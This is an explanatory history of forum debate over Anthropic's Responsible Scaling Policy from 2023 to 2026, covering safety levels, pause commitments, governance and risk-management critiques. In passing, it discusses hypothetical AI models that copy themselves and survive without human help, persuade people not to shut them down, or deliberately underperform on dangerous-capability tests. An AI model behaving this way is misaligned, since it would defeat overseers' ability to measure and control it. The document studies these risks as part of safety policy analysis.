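# How LessWrong and the EA Forum judged Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

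## What the policy says and who was judging it

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary document in which Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks as its models grow more capable. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic rewrote it in October 2024 and again in February 2026, with smaller revisions in between and since.

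Much of the public argument about the policy has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), two websites where many people who work on risks from advanced AI discuss them. Users there have disputed every major version. Most of the disputes come back to the fact that Anthropic promised to hold back under certain conditions, but also judges whether those conditions are met and can rewrite the promise.

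The policy covers only catastrophic risks. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined these as risks of large-scale disasters, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company considered two ways this could happen. Someone could misuse a model, for example to build a biological weapon, or a model could act and spread on its own in ways its makers never intended. Other company policies covered bias, misinformation and privacy.

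### If-then commitments and METR's proposal

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments, which are promises to have specified protections in place if a model reaches a specified capability. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic said that under its policy, if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards exist.

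Such a promise is appealing partly because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the future. Someone who thinks AI models will never help anyone make a weapon gives up very little by signing, because they expect the condition never to be met, while someone who expects it to be met next year gets a commitment to stop. But the promise then depends heavily on the tests that decide whether the condition has been met.

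The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 METR was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic credited Christiano and ARC Evals in version 1.0, and METR published its own account of the general idea later that month. METR wanted a company to name the capabilities at which further scaling (making models more capable) would be unsafe, and to describe the protections it would need by then. The company would test often enough to catch early signs of these capabilities and be ready to pause if its protections lagged. It would also let outsiders check on it and make sure it could not change the policy hastily or in secret.

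METR presented this as a middle ground between people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. It also hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a trial run for regulation, since companies can adopt them much faster than governments can pass laws. METR held that a company's adoption of such a policy should be a reliable sign that it will notice when scaling has become too dangerous and will react, which is a fairly demanding standard.

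METR itself raised the obvious worry that careful developers might slow down while careless ones went as fast as they could. It therefore suggested that companies could include an escape clause. A company could keep scaling past its own limits if it believed that the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high and that it had exhausted the other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that applied to every developer, including itself. The clause was designed to be embarrassing to use, but the company alone would decide whether the conditions were met.

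Anthropic's 2023 exception was narrower than METR's. Version 1.0 allows for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state is scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent and AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as it could. A competitor that was merely less careful might have met METR's condition, but not come close to meeting Anthropic's. In a footnote, Anthropic also said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, because the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

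Anthropic later described its 2023 promise in equally strict terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, summarized it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, added that the earlier policy had bound the company whether or not other developers did the same.

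### The safety levels in version 1.0

Anthropic organised its commitments into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. Each level describes what a model can do and what protections those capabilities call for, including all the protections from the levels below.

ASL-1 covers models that plainly cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at that level may offer some information about biological weapons, but the information is either no better than what a search engine finds or too unreliable to be useful. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive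 without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks.

Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. It promised to write the definition, and the tests for it, before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and admitted that the scheme involved some "building the airplane while flying it". It initially guessed that ASL-4 would mean something like a model that had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or one that could greatly speed up a hostile AI programme.

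The protections come in two kinds, with different deadlines. Containment measures deal with the danger of merely possessing a model, chiefly theft. Anthropic had to have these in place before training an ASL-3 model. Security had to be good enough that criminal and terrorist groups would be unlikely to get the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and states could do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures deal with misuse by people with access to the model, including the company's own staff, and had to be ready before anyone used it. The hardest of them was a test in which world-class experts would try to get seriously dangerous help from the model and had to fail. Anthropic expected the test to take at least many dozens of hours per topic.

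Suppose Anthropic tests a half-trained model, finds no warning sign of ASL-3, and continues training. The next test is due when the model's effective compute has grown fourfold. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so using twice the computation with methods that are twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase. Anthropic also promised to test at least every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without a large new training run.

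Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so a model that only just triggers the warning should need about six times as much effective compute to become as dangerous as the ASL-3 definition describes. The margin is deliberately larger than the fourfold interval between tests. In the worst case, a model trained with 100 units of effective compute falls just short of the warning sign at its last test. The next test comes at 400 units, and the danger level is at about 600. Effective compute could still grow by half before the model reached that level, so training can continue while the testers evaluate it.

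The value of this arithmetic depends on the testing. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may look harmless in a test while still having the dangerous knowledge, and a thief could remove the refusals with a little more training. Testers therefore have to try hard to bring out everything a model can do, which is called elicitation. Version 1.0 counts a model as ASL-3 if extra work costing less than 1% of the original training would give it the dangerous ability. But Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do, so the factor of six was a design target that nobody could reliably measure.

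Now suppose that at 400 units the model does well enough on questions about biological weapons to trigger the warning. If the ASL-3 containment measures are ready, Anthropic applies them and continues training, provided it has also defined ASL-4 and its tests. It can release the model once the deployment measures are ready too. If the containment measures are not ready, Anthropic must pause training and work out how dangerous the model really is.

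That analysis can end in several ways:

- Anthropic finds that the test was too strict and that the model is nowhere near ASL-3. It writes new tests, amends the policy through the formal procedure and resumes training.
- Anthropic finds that the model is close to ASL-3. Training stays stopped until the containment measures are in place.
- Anthropic finds that the model is already past ASL-3. It locks down the weights immediately, and senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of security, decide whether the danger is great enough to delete them.

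If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the policy also required Anthropic to stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which its partners would keep the models they already had.

A sceptic will most want to scrutinise a finding that a test was too strict, because the company that would have to pause also makes that finding, and nobody outside its own governing bodies has to agree. Without some way to correct a bad test, though, a policy would sometimes stop a company for no good reason.

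### Who can change the policy

Under version 1.0, the board of directors had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company created the Trust to elect a growing share of the board, rising to a majority within four years. The Trust could give its opinion on policy changes but not veto them, so its main influence came from electing directors. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

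The procedure has hardly changed since. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic then publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog. It does not have to give the public advance notice or a chance to comment.

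| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with ASL-1 to ASL-3 and a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | First rewrite, with separate capability thresholds and more flexible testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds beyond ASL-3; end of the promise to define each next level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard, with fewer kinds of insider in scope |
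| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Second rewrite, with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap; end of the unilateral commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
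| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another revision of the AI research threshold; new rules on who sees unredacted Risk Reports |

Anthropic released the second version of the policy thirteen months after the first, but after February 2026 it issued four revisions in under five months. As of early July 2026, its public list of versions included marked-up comparisons for 2.2 and for 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The changelog entry for 3.0 is two sentences and a link to the post in which Anthropic (2026) explained its thinking. Anyone who wanted to know exactly what the bigger rewrites had removed had to compare the texts themselves, and some of the forum posts in this history began as such comparisons.

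Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists recent changes to the policy, and the topics match the revisions up to 3.4. No later version had been found by mid-November 2026, though at this rate of revision another may follow soon.

Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported on a 10 November stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that was by then reviewing Anthropic's work from outside, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November.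 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### The two forums and their ties to Anthropic

LessWrong is a discussion site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It began with essays on human reasoning and became one of the main places where people argue about whether advanced AI will be safe. Oliver Habryka runs it through a nonprofit called Lightcone Infrastructure, and he often criticizes Anthropic in its threads. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and AI risk is one of its main causes. The two sites share many users, who often post the same piece on both.

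Anthropic employees post and comment on both forums, sometimes to explain the policy and sometimes to defend it. They know things that other users do not, and many presumably hold shares in the company. One such employee is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, not to be confused with Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent critic of AI companies' safety policies.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of work on AI risk, and argued publicly for if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic in 2025. He later gave his own account of what the original policy was for. Readers had reason to take his early posts seriously, because he had thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone. But they also had reason to keep in mind that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and that his household would gain if the company did well.

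The community also has institutional ties to Anthropic. Christiano, whose group had developed the idea of such policies, was one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So was Zach Robinson, who at the time led Effective Ventures US, part of the legal umbrella over the Centre for Effective Altruism, and later led the Centre itself. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, who took part in it, have been major funders of organisations in the community. These ties don't settle who was right about the policy, but they could make people too gentle with friends, or harsher when they feel that friends have let them down.

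Users of both forums vote posts and comments up or down, and the total, called karma, appears beside each one. Karma is not a reliable poll of users' opinions. Votes are weighted, and on LessWrong a strong vote from a long-standing user counts several times as much as a newcomer's. People also upvote things for being clear, new or useful, and comments have a separate agreement vote because karma was not meant to measure agreement. A well-known author or a good spot on the front page brings in more readers and so more votes.

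Comment counts are no better, because two people who disagree at length can produce dozens of comments on a post that everyone else has ignored, while a post that most readers accept may draw hardly any. The voters are also self-selected, since they care enough about AI risk to read long threads about a company's internal rules. They include Anthropic's employees and its fiercest critics, and because votes are anonymous, nobody can exclude either group's votes from the total.

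## Autumn 2023: was the first policy a way to pause?

In March 2023, six months before Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did. But by the autumn, many people on LessWrong and the EA Forum were using the word "pause" for what they wanted or wanted to avoid. Anthropic had now promised to pause under certain conditions, and people on the forums disagreed about whether this was a better version of the letter's idea or a way of delaying a pause.

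The most popular posts of that autumn supported policies like Anthropic's. elifland's LessWrong topic page *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) lists one by Paul Christiano with 220 karma, one by Holden Karnofsky with 200 and one by Evan Hubinger with 164. Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) judged the policies by the standards of ordinary risk management and has 123. Much of the criticism appeared in comments under the supportive posts, so these scores make the reception look warmer than it was.

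### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger published *RSPs are pauses done right* on 14 October 2023. He disclosed at the top of the post that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy.

Hubinger's first premise was that the people campaigning for a pause had no coherent policy to offer. He was glad of their campaign because it built public support for regulation. But he thought governments and companies could do little with a demand that didn't specify exactly what should stop and when it could start again. The six-month pause was specific, but he claimed that nobody really liked it or was still arguing for it.

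Hubinger's second premise was that responsible scaling policies are specific, because test results determine whether a company may continue. This requires reliable tests, and he distinguished between two kinds. A capabilities evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it were trying to, such as copying itself onto other computers. A safety evaluation measures when a model would actually try to do something, such as persuading people not to shut it down. He thought careful engineers could already run capabilities evaluations reliably, provided they trained the model further on the task being tested, but nobody yet knew how to run reliable safety evaluations.

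For the time being, he thought, that was tolerable. If a model isn't able to take over, it doesn't matter much whether it would like to. The harder tests become necessary only when models might be capable of it, and Hubinger sketched how the world could be ready by then:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling at certain capabilities and to resume only once they meet set targets for safety and security.
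2. Governments use these promises as the basis for binding regulation.
3. Researchers learn enough about the inner workings of models to test whether a company really understands its own.
4. Governments require companies to pass that test before scaling any model that might be able to take over.
5. Companies either pass or stay blocked, in which case they have a strong reason to move resources from scaling to understanding.

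He presented this as one way for things to go well and not as a forecast.

The third premise was that people with different views on AI could agree to the policy. Its strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than profits they are already making. People who doubt the danger lose little by accepting the policy, as with any if-then commitment. Many supporters of open-source AI can accept it too, because models below the thresholds stay unrestricted.

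Finally, Hubinger argued that voluntary promises are a good way to get laws. If 80% of an industry has committed to a standard and the other 20% is going ahead without it, a government has an obvious problem that is fairly easy to solve. He also thought that campaigners gain influence by winning, so a modest early success would make the next one easier and wouldn't use up limited political goodwill.

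Hubinger therefore argued that pause campaigners presumably had some idea of what would end a pause, and that they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into their policies. If they had no such condition, he argued, they wanted a permanent stop. He sympathised with that but did not think it realistic yet, and he thought that even a stop would most likely come about through a policy with thresholds that were nearly impossible to meet.

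This is a good argument for a kind of policy, but a weaker one for Anthropic's policy itself. In October 2023, only the first of the five steps had begun, and only at one company. Hubinger told a commenter that he did not want the thread to become about Anthropic's policy in particular. That was reasonable, but it was the only real example readers had.

### Christiano and Karnofsky

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano made a more guarded case than Hubinger did, despite his ties to the idea and to Anthropic. He thought that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately, and that a global, enforced and lasting pause covering computer hardware would reduce risk more than company policies could. But he expected such a pause to be politically difficult and costly, and didn't want it to be the only option. He was less sure that pausing large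 training runs in the West alone would help, because hardware would pile up in the meantime and some development would move to countries with laxer rules.

He therefore defended company policies as a step towards regulation, and said he would have serious reservations about them if he thought they made regulation harder. In his view, voluntary promises would never cover every company or come with enough oversight, but they could make companies hurry to build protections and give the public something definite to criticise.

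Christiano liked that version 1.0 tied concrete test results to concrete actions, stated a security goal, and required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before scaling past ASL-3. He put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. But he found the tests very rough, saw no audits that would let outsiders trust the company's security, and wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy.

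The most disputed claim in his post was that a very good policy, well implemented, could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. One commenter called this wild, arguing that even if every test worked, the likely result was a pause of a few years, which would not help much if making AI safe turned out to be extremely hard.

Christiano replied that he had international regulation in mind, and that a very good policy would force a much longer pause if the problem proved that hard. He expected clear signs of danger to appear before any catastrophe, and thought most of the risk came from people failing to act on them. He also expected developers to put vastly more effort into safety in a world that had halted a ten-trillion-dollar industry over it. The commenter raised their estimate slightly, from about 1.15 times less risk to about 1.25. The two mostly disagreed about how hard it is to make AI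 safe, which no company policy could settle. Neither was estimating the effect of version 1.0, which a policymaker who heard only "ten times less risk" could easily have missed.

Karnofsky, then still at Open Philanthropy, wrote *We're Not Ready* partly because people kept asking him whether he favoured a pause. He answered that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, at between 10% and 90% if companies developed very advanced systems soon and on the current path. The pause he had in mind would cover new hardware and better algorithms as well as larger models, and might last for decades, perhaps with small steps forward in between. He disclosed that his household had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

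He worried about a partial pause. If governments banned large training runs but let hardware and algorithms improve, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended or someone found a way round it. A badly enforced ban might also stop the most careful developers while others carried on. But he thought a US law against training anything larger than the current best models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first. He thought it would be bad to impose a pause through an executive order that the next president would probably overturn. He held both opinions with little confidence.

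Policies like Anthropic's appealed to Karnofsky because people who disagreed with him about the danger could still support them. A broad coalition could agree that some conditions would justify a pause and argue about the exact conditions later. He said the policies were not enough and that regulation would be necessary, and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

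All three supporters wanted governments to act, and two of them would have preferred an immediate global pause. They disagreed with the critics largely about tactics. Akash, a critic who commented under Karnofsky's post, thought a weak measure could be worse than none because it might use up a rare moment of political attention. The British government wanted to show that it took AI seriously, and companies could offer it a mild solution. Karnofsky thought this unlikely. He argued that if there was real political support for strict rules, politicians would treat the industry's proposal as a minimum, and if there wasn't, even a conditional pause would be a large gain. Neither man had much evidence in 2023 for his prediction about the politics.

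### Stop until it is safe, or continue until it is dangerous

Several people who wanted a pause denied that their proposal was as vague as Hubinger claimed. In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, one said he was very willing to defend the six-month pause. When asked how much longer than six months it should last, he agreed that the conditions for ending it might look a lot like a responsible scaling policy, but he wanted companies to stop until there were policies that countries around the world could accept. He did not expect the next generation of models to cause extinction, but he didn't trust anyone's intuition enough to put the chance of extinction below 1% for each tenfold increase in scale. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths.

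As this reply shows, two people can agree on the conditions for safe scaling and still disagree about what companies should do before anyone has met them, a possibility that Hubinger's challenge overlooks. Version 1.0 lets Anthropic keep scaling until a test shows a warning sign, whereas a moratorium would stop everyone from scaling until someone has shown that it is safe. Adding the moratorium's end condition to a policy like Anthropic's would not make it a moratorium unless the policy also required the company to stop immediately.

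Christiano accepted that unforeseen dangers were a valid reason for concern, but said that critics could not shift the burden of proof to companies just by declaring that it lay there. They would have to persuade governments or developers. He himself would have voted for a lower threshold than ASL-3, or for stricter protections on anything larger than LLaMA, an early Meta model. He regarded company policies as a compromise with people who saw less danger than he did.

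Another objection was that some of what matters cannot yet be turned into a test. A commenter under Hubinger's essay suggested ending a pause when scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction. Nobody can turn that into a benchmark, and the commenter thought this was why the demand for a pause had to stay vague. Another commenter, on the Alignment Forum copy of *RSPs are pauses done right*, feared that pressure for concrete proposals would make researchers concentrate on whatever they could measure and present "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself".

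Hubinger answered that capabilities evaluations were already concrete, and that he had openly left the safety evaluations unspecified. He granted that his story assumed somebody would solve a hard problem, but said the same was true of every other story in which things went well, and he invited critics to offer one that didn't. One commenter objected that this put an unfair burden on critics, since a person can notice that a plan depends on an unsolved problem without having a better plan.

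Hubinger had also argued that it hardly mattered which dangerous capabilities a company tested, because most of them would rise together. A commenter pointed out that this might stop being true once companies had a reason to pass the tests, because they could train a model to do badly on the tested skills and leave related skills intact. This is a real weakness in the argument, since the correlation comes from models that nobody has yet tried to get past such a test. Hubinger had partly allowed for it by asking for outside auditors and saying that researchers should check the correlation directly.

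### The ideal policy and the existing one

In one of the longest replies to Hubinger, a commenter accused supporters of a motte-and-bailey, in which they won support with the bold claim that responsible scaling policies can keep AI safe, then retreated under attack to the modest claim that Anthropic's first attempt was better than nothing. The commenter feared that policymakers would hear about the ideal policy and assume that companies already had it.

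To make the difference plain, the commenter described what a good policy would contain:

- A list of specific tests for specific dangerous capabilities.
- A stated result at which the company stops, and another at which it may resume.
- Named safeguards for each case, with reasons to expect them to work.
- Evidence that the tests will exist in time, will work, and will err on the side of caution.
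- Some way of dealing with competitors who refuse to take part or who adopt an empty policy of their own.

Version 1.0 did poorly by this standard. The commenter counted only three main commitments in its 22 pages: to test regularly, to secure dangerous models and to define ASL-4 later. For the systems that worried the commenter most, Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust it to work something out. This criticism is a little harsh, because version 1.0 also required a fairly demanding expert test before the release of an ASL-3 model. But it is right about ASL-4, which Christiano also wanted Anthropic to make clearer.

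Another commenter replied that Anthropic had not written the ideal policy because nobody knew how to. This commenter agreed that the existing commitments were clearly insufficient, but said that Anthropic had promised to add better ones in time and that critics who wanted something stronger should propose it. The first commenter answered that a week or two of work and a few advisers would probably be enough to produce stronger commitments, though Anthropic might well refuse to adopt them. More importantly, the first commenter argued, if nobody could write an adequate policy, supporters should be telling governments that, and saying that the world might need to pause for decades.

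Much of the anger was about tone. METR had presented its proposal as a middle ground, which made people who wanted a moratorium sound unrealistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a podcast on 6 October, calling an indefinite or fixed-length pause an "extreme position" that did not make much sense to him. A commenter quoted him under Hubinger's post *RSPs are pauses done right*. Hubinger distanced himself from that attitude and said he was happy to see people push for strong measures. But he defended his title as a plain statement that these policies were the most effective way to pause that he knew of. One reader pointed out that the best available option might still not work.

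The critics seem to have had a point about METR at least. In the text it posted on the EA Forum in 2023, METR described the policies as one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes. In the current text of *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR still expects good policies to reduce risk significantly if companies adopt them widely. But it adds that it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient, which is close to what critics had asked it to say.

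### Would anything make Anthropic stop?

Akash also complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would let it continue. Hubinger replied that Akash could not have read the policy. He quoted its statement that Anthropic would pause scaling or delay release whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures, then gave the definition of ASL-3 and the accompanying protections. He called the criticism lazy, and other users told him that an AI company's employee should be more patient.

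Oliver Habryka agreed with Akash. He argued that the conditions for continuing to train were mostly security measures, which would cost money but which Anthropic knew how to carry out and could complete whenever it liked. He could not picture the company wanting to keep scaling and being unable to. Habryka compared this with OpenAI's promise to use a substantial share of its computing power for alignment research. That promise also committed resources, but he thought nobody would call it a commitment to pause.

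Hubinger conceded that Anthropic could always meet the security conditions with enough time and effort, and that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause scaling. But Anthropic had promised to wait if a model reached ASL-3 before the security was ready, and he saw a reasonable chance that this would happen. He also thought weak conditions made sense at that stage, because merely possessing a model that had only just reached ASL-3 posed little risk. He expected the serious danger to come later, so a lot depended on how Anthropic defined ASL-4. He still maintained that Anthropic had committed to pause under certain circumstances, a claim that other users would later compare with the company's conduct in 2026. Habryka thought the claim was barely true in the literal sense and gave people a false impression.

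Hubinger suggested a prediction market on whether the security commitments would cause a pause, and someone set one up. At one point it put the chance of a pause of at least a month at 35%. One critic said this had shifted them somewhat towards seeing the commitment as more concrete than it had looked. Markets like this often have few traders, so the figure is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do, but it suggests that people at the time did not see the promise as obviously empty.

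In a related thread, a defender of the policy gave what may be the best answer to Habryka. The defender argued that the policy is a conditional pause. A company has to stop only if its protections aren't ready in time, so it has a reason to prepare early to avoid stopping. On this view, the policy may have worked as intended even if no pause ever happens.

That is a sound defence of if-then commitments in general, but it depends on the standard being hard to meet. If a company never pauses, an outsider will struggle to tell whether it worked hard to be ready or set itself an easy task. The critic in that thread argued that ASL-4 had this problem. Anthropic had to publish a definition and tests, but nothing obliged it to make them good. The defender agreed that this part of the policy was an IOU, and predicted a controversy over whether Anthropic had got it right when the time came. They also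 leaned towards putting the burden of proof on companies that want to scale, but worried that researchers might need more capable models to gather the evidence of safety.

### Habryka and Greenblatt on the unpaid IOU

Habryka discussed the subject at greater length with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, in the written dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). Greenblatt argued the more hopeful side. He thought good policies might cut risk about fivefold, less than the tenfold cut Christiano had suggested.

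They quickly agreed that the name was bad. "Responsible scaling policy" implies that a company can scale responsibly and will keep scaling. Joe Collman, a commenter on Hubinger's essay, had made the same point by comparing it with a "responsible fishing policy", which nobody would expect to end fishing. Christiano had also conceded that the name might give a false sense of security. Habryka proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. Companies would say when they would stop and resume, and everyone else could criticise the answers. Greenblatt preferred this name but noted that it left out the safeguards, which partly determine whether a company needs to stop.

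Habryka also offered a reason why the policy was vague where it mattered most. A document can describe what a company expects to do, or it can bind the company to do it. If people treat every statement as binding, he argued, the company's leaders will avoid writing down what they think about the hardest decisions, because they may need to change their minds. Greenblatt thought it was mostly good that commitments are difficult to back out of, since this discourages a company from weakening its safety rules. He suggested that a policy could mark some parts as firm and others as a best guess, as Anthropic had more or less done with its early ideas about ASL-4.

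Greenblatt put the chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and reasonably specific safeguards within two years at about 60%, assuming that no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Habryka roughly agreed, but worried about the other 40%. In that case, he thought, the policy would have persuaded people to stop pressing Anthropic about building dangerous AI, and its most important part would never have been written. He feared that by then so many safety researchers would work for AI companies or depend on their goodwill that nobody with influence would be free to object. Greenblatt shared the worry about this growing dependence, but he thought that people could withhold their full support until Anthropic delivered the tests and safeguards, and that METR, the Trust and honest employees would continue to hold the company to its promise.

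They disagreed most about testing. Greenblatt thought researchers could build tests to detect when a model was becoming dangerous, even if the model did badly on purpose. Habryka found that plausible for a model nobody had tuned to pass. But he doubted that any test would stay reliable once a company had to pass it to continue, because the company would have billions of dollars at stake in finding a way past it. Greenblatt agreed that tests for when to move forward were much harder than tests for when to worry. He hoped developers could keep early systems under control without knowing the systems' goals, by making sure that a model could not do serious damage before somebody caught it.

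In a later comment, Greenblatt broadly stood by the dialogue but was more cynical. He wished he had said that AI companies probably wouldn't pause unilaterally, and that the real hope for voluntary policies was to build consensus and encourage companies to develop safeguards. He also no longer expected companies to commit in advance to specific tests that were hard to cheat, and thought they might instead let an outside body review their evidence and publish its opinion of the risk.

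### Looking back from 2024 and 2025

At the start of 2025, a reviewer returned to Hubinger's essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, and reached a similar view. The reviewer wrote that it was wrong to call voluntary policies pauses done right, but that the description could be roughly right for policies that governments enforce, preferably through international agreement. The reviewer also thought the plan looked less likely to work than it had in 2023. They saw no probable route to getting 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies if powerful AI arrived soon, and doubted that American law would make such policies binding even if companies adopted them. Anthropic had still not added its requirements for ASL-4.

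Hubinger objected that he had stressed regulation about as strongly as he could, since it was the second step of his story. The reviewer accepted this, but thought the title suggested something else and that the essay should have said outright that voluntary policies were unlikely to be enough. Both were right about the text, since the full essay made clear that its argument depended on governments but the title did not.

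Some time after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, someone posted a long review of the policy under Anthropic's original LessWrong announcement. The reviewer began by saying that version 1.0 had probably done a lot to make if-then commitments common. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since published frameworks of their own, many companies had promised at Seoul to write one, and a California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols by law. Hubinger's first step had gone further than sceptics might have expected, though the reviewer judged the other companies' policies and governance substantially worse than Anthropic's.

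The reviewer complained that Anthropic had misled people, or at least the AI safety community. In the announcement, the company had said that its system implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if scaling outran its safety procedures. The reviewer accepted that this might be technically true, but many readers took it to mean that Anthropic would stop until its models were reasonably safe. The reviewer didn't expect that, because Anthropic could amend the policy to require less and had made no commitments for ASL-4, the level at which a model might threaten human survival. Its ASL-3 protections were also vague, and no independent analysis showed that they reduced the risk enough.

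This criticism is unusual because the reviewer thought that whether Anthropic should pause depended on what others did. If Anthropic was more responsible than its rivals, as the reviewer tentatively believed, then going ahead without adequate safeguards was probably better overall. The reviewer suspected that many employees expected more caution from the company than it would show, and more than would be wise given the competition. Some had presumably joined partly because of that expectation. The reviewer therefore wanted the leadership to tell staff, and ideally the public, how likely the company was to abandon its commitments in order to stay competitive.

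The review also answered three objections that Anthropic's defenders might raise:

- *Most people think that catastrophic AI is far off, so departing from the policy is an unlikely case that needs no emphasis.* The reviewer replied that Anthropic's own leaders thought it could come soon. The company could simply have said that the policy described what a responsible developer would do if it could remain competitive while doing it.
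- *If other companies had similar policies, Anthropic would keep its promises, so the fault lies with them.* That might be so, the reviewer answered, but Anthropic could still describe the situation accurately.
- *Candour would hurt Anthropic's business, and pressing the better company to hurt itself helps the worse ones.* The reviewer called this pretty fair. Even so, Anthropic could avoid misleading statements and keep its own staff informed, and if the safety community let flattering errors stand, companies would learn to exploit it.

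The third objection is the hardest to dismiss because it applies to almost any criticism of the most careful company in a race. But it is a better defense of Anthropic saying nothing than of Anthropic making a misleading promise, and people were using the company's promises to decide where to work and which policies to back. One reader replied that openness about such things helps a company become and stay a good actor, but feared that Anthropic might solve the problem by making fewer statements.

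## Autumn 2023: the objection from risk management

Most critics that autumn compared Anthropic's policy with a pause, but Simeon Campos compared it with practice in other dangerous industries. Campos, whose organisation SaferAI would later rate AI companies' policies, published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* on 25 October 2023, eleven days after Hubinger defended the policies as a form of pause. He had spent four to six months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and about ten months working on AI standards at European and international bodies. He thanked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others for comments, but noted that their help did not mean they endorsed the piece.

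Campos liked two of the ideas behind the policies: that a company should have to meet stated safety requirements before it continues, and that it should test its models rigorously. But he thought ordinary risk management already included both, along with several things the policies left out.

### What ordinary risk management does

Risk management, as Campos described it, means showing that a risk is small enough to accept. The names of the steps vary between industries, but the order is roughly this:

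1. Decide how much risk is tolerable, in terms of both likelihood and severity.
2. Search systematically for everything that could go wrong.
3. Estimate how likely each hazard is and how much harm it would do.
4. Change the product, or the way people use it, until every estimate falls within the limit.
5. Keep checking that the estimates still hold and that nobody has missed a hazard.
6. Tell the people who bear the risk how large it is and what the company has done about it.

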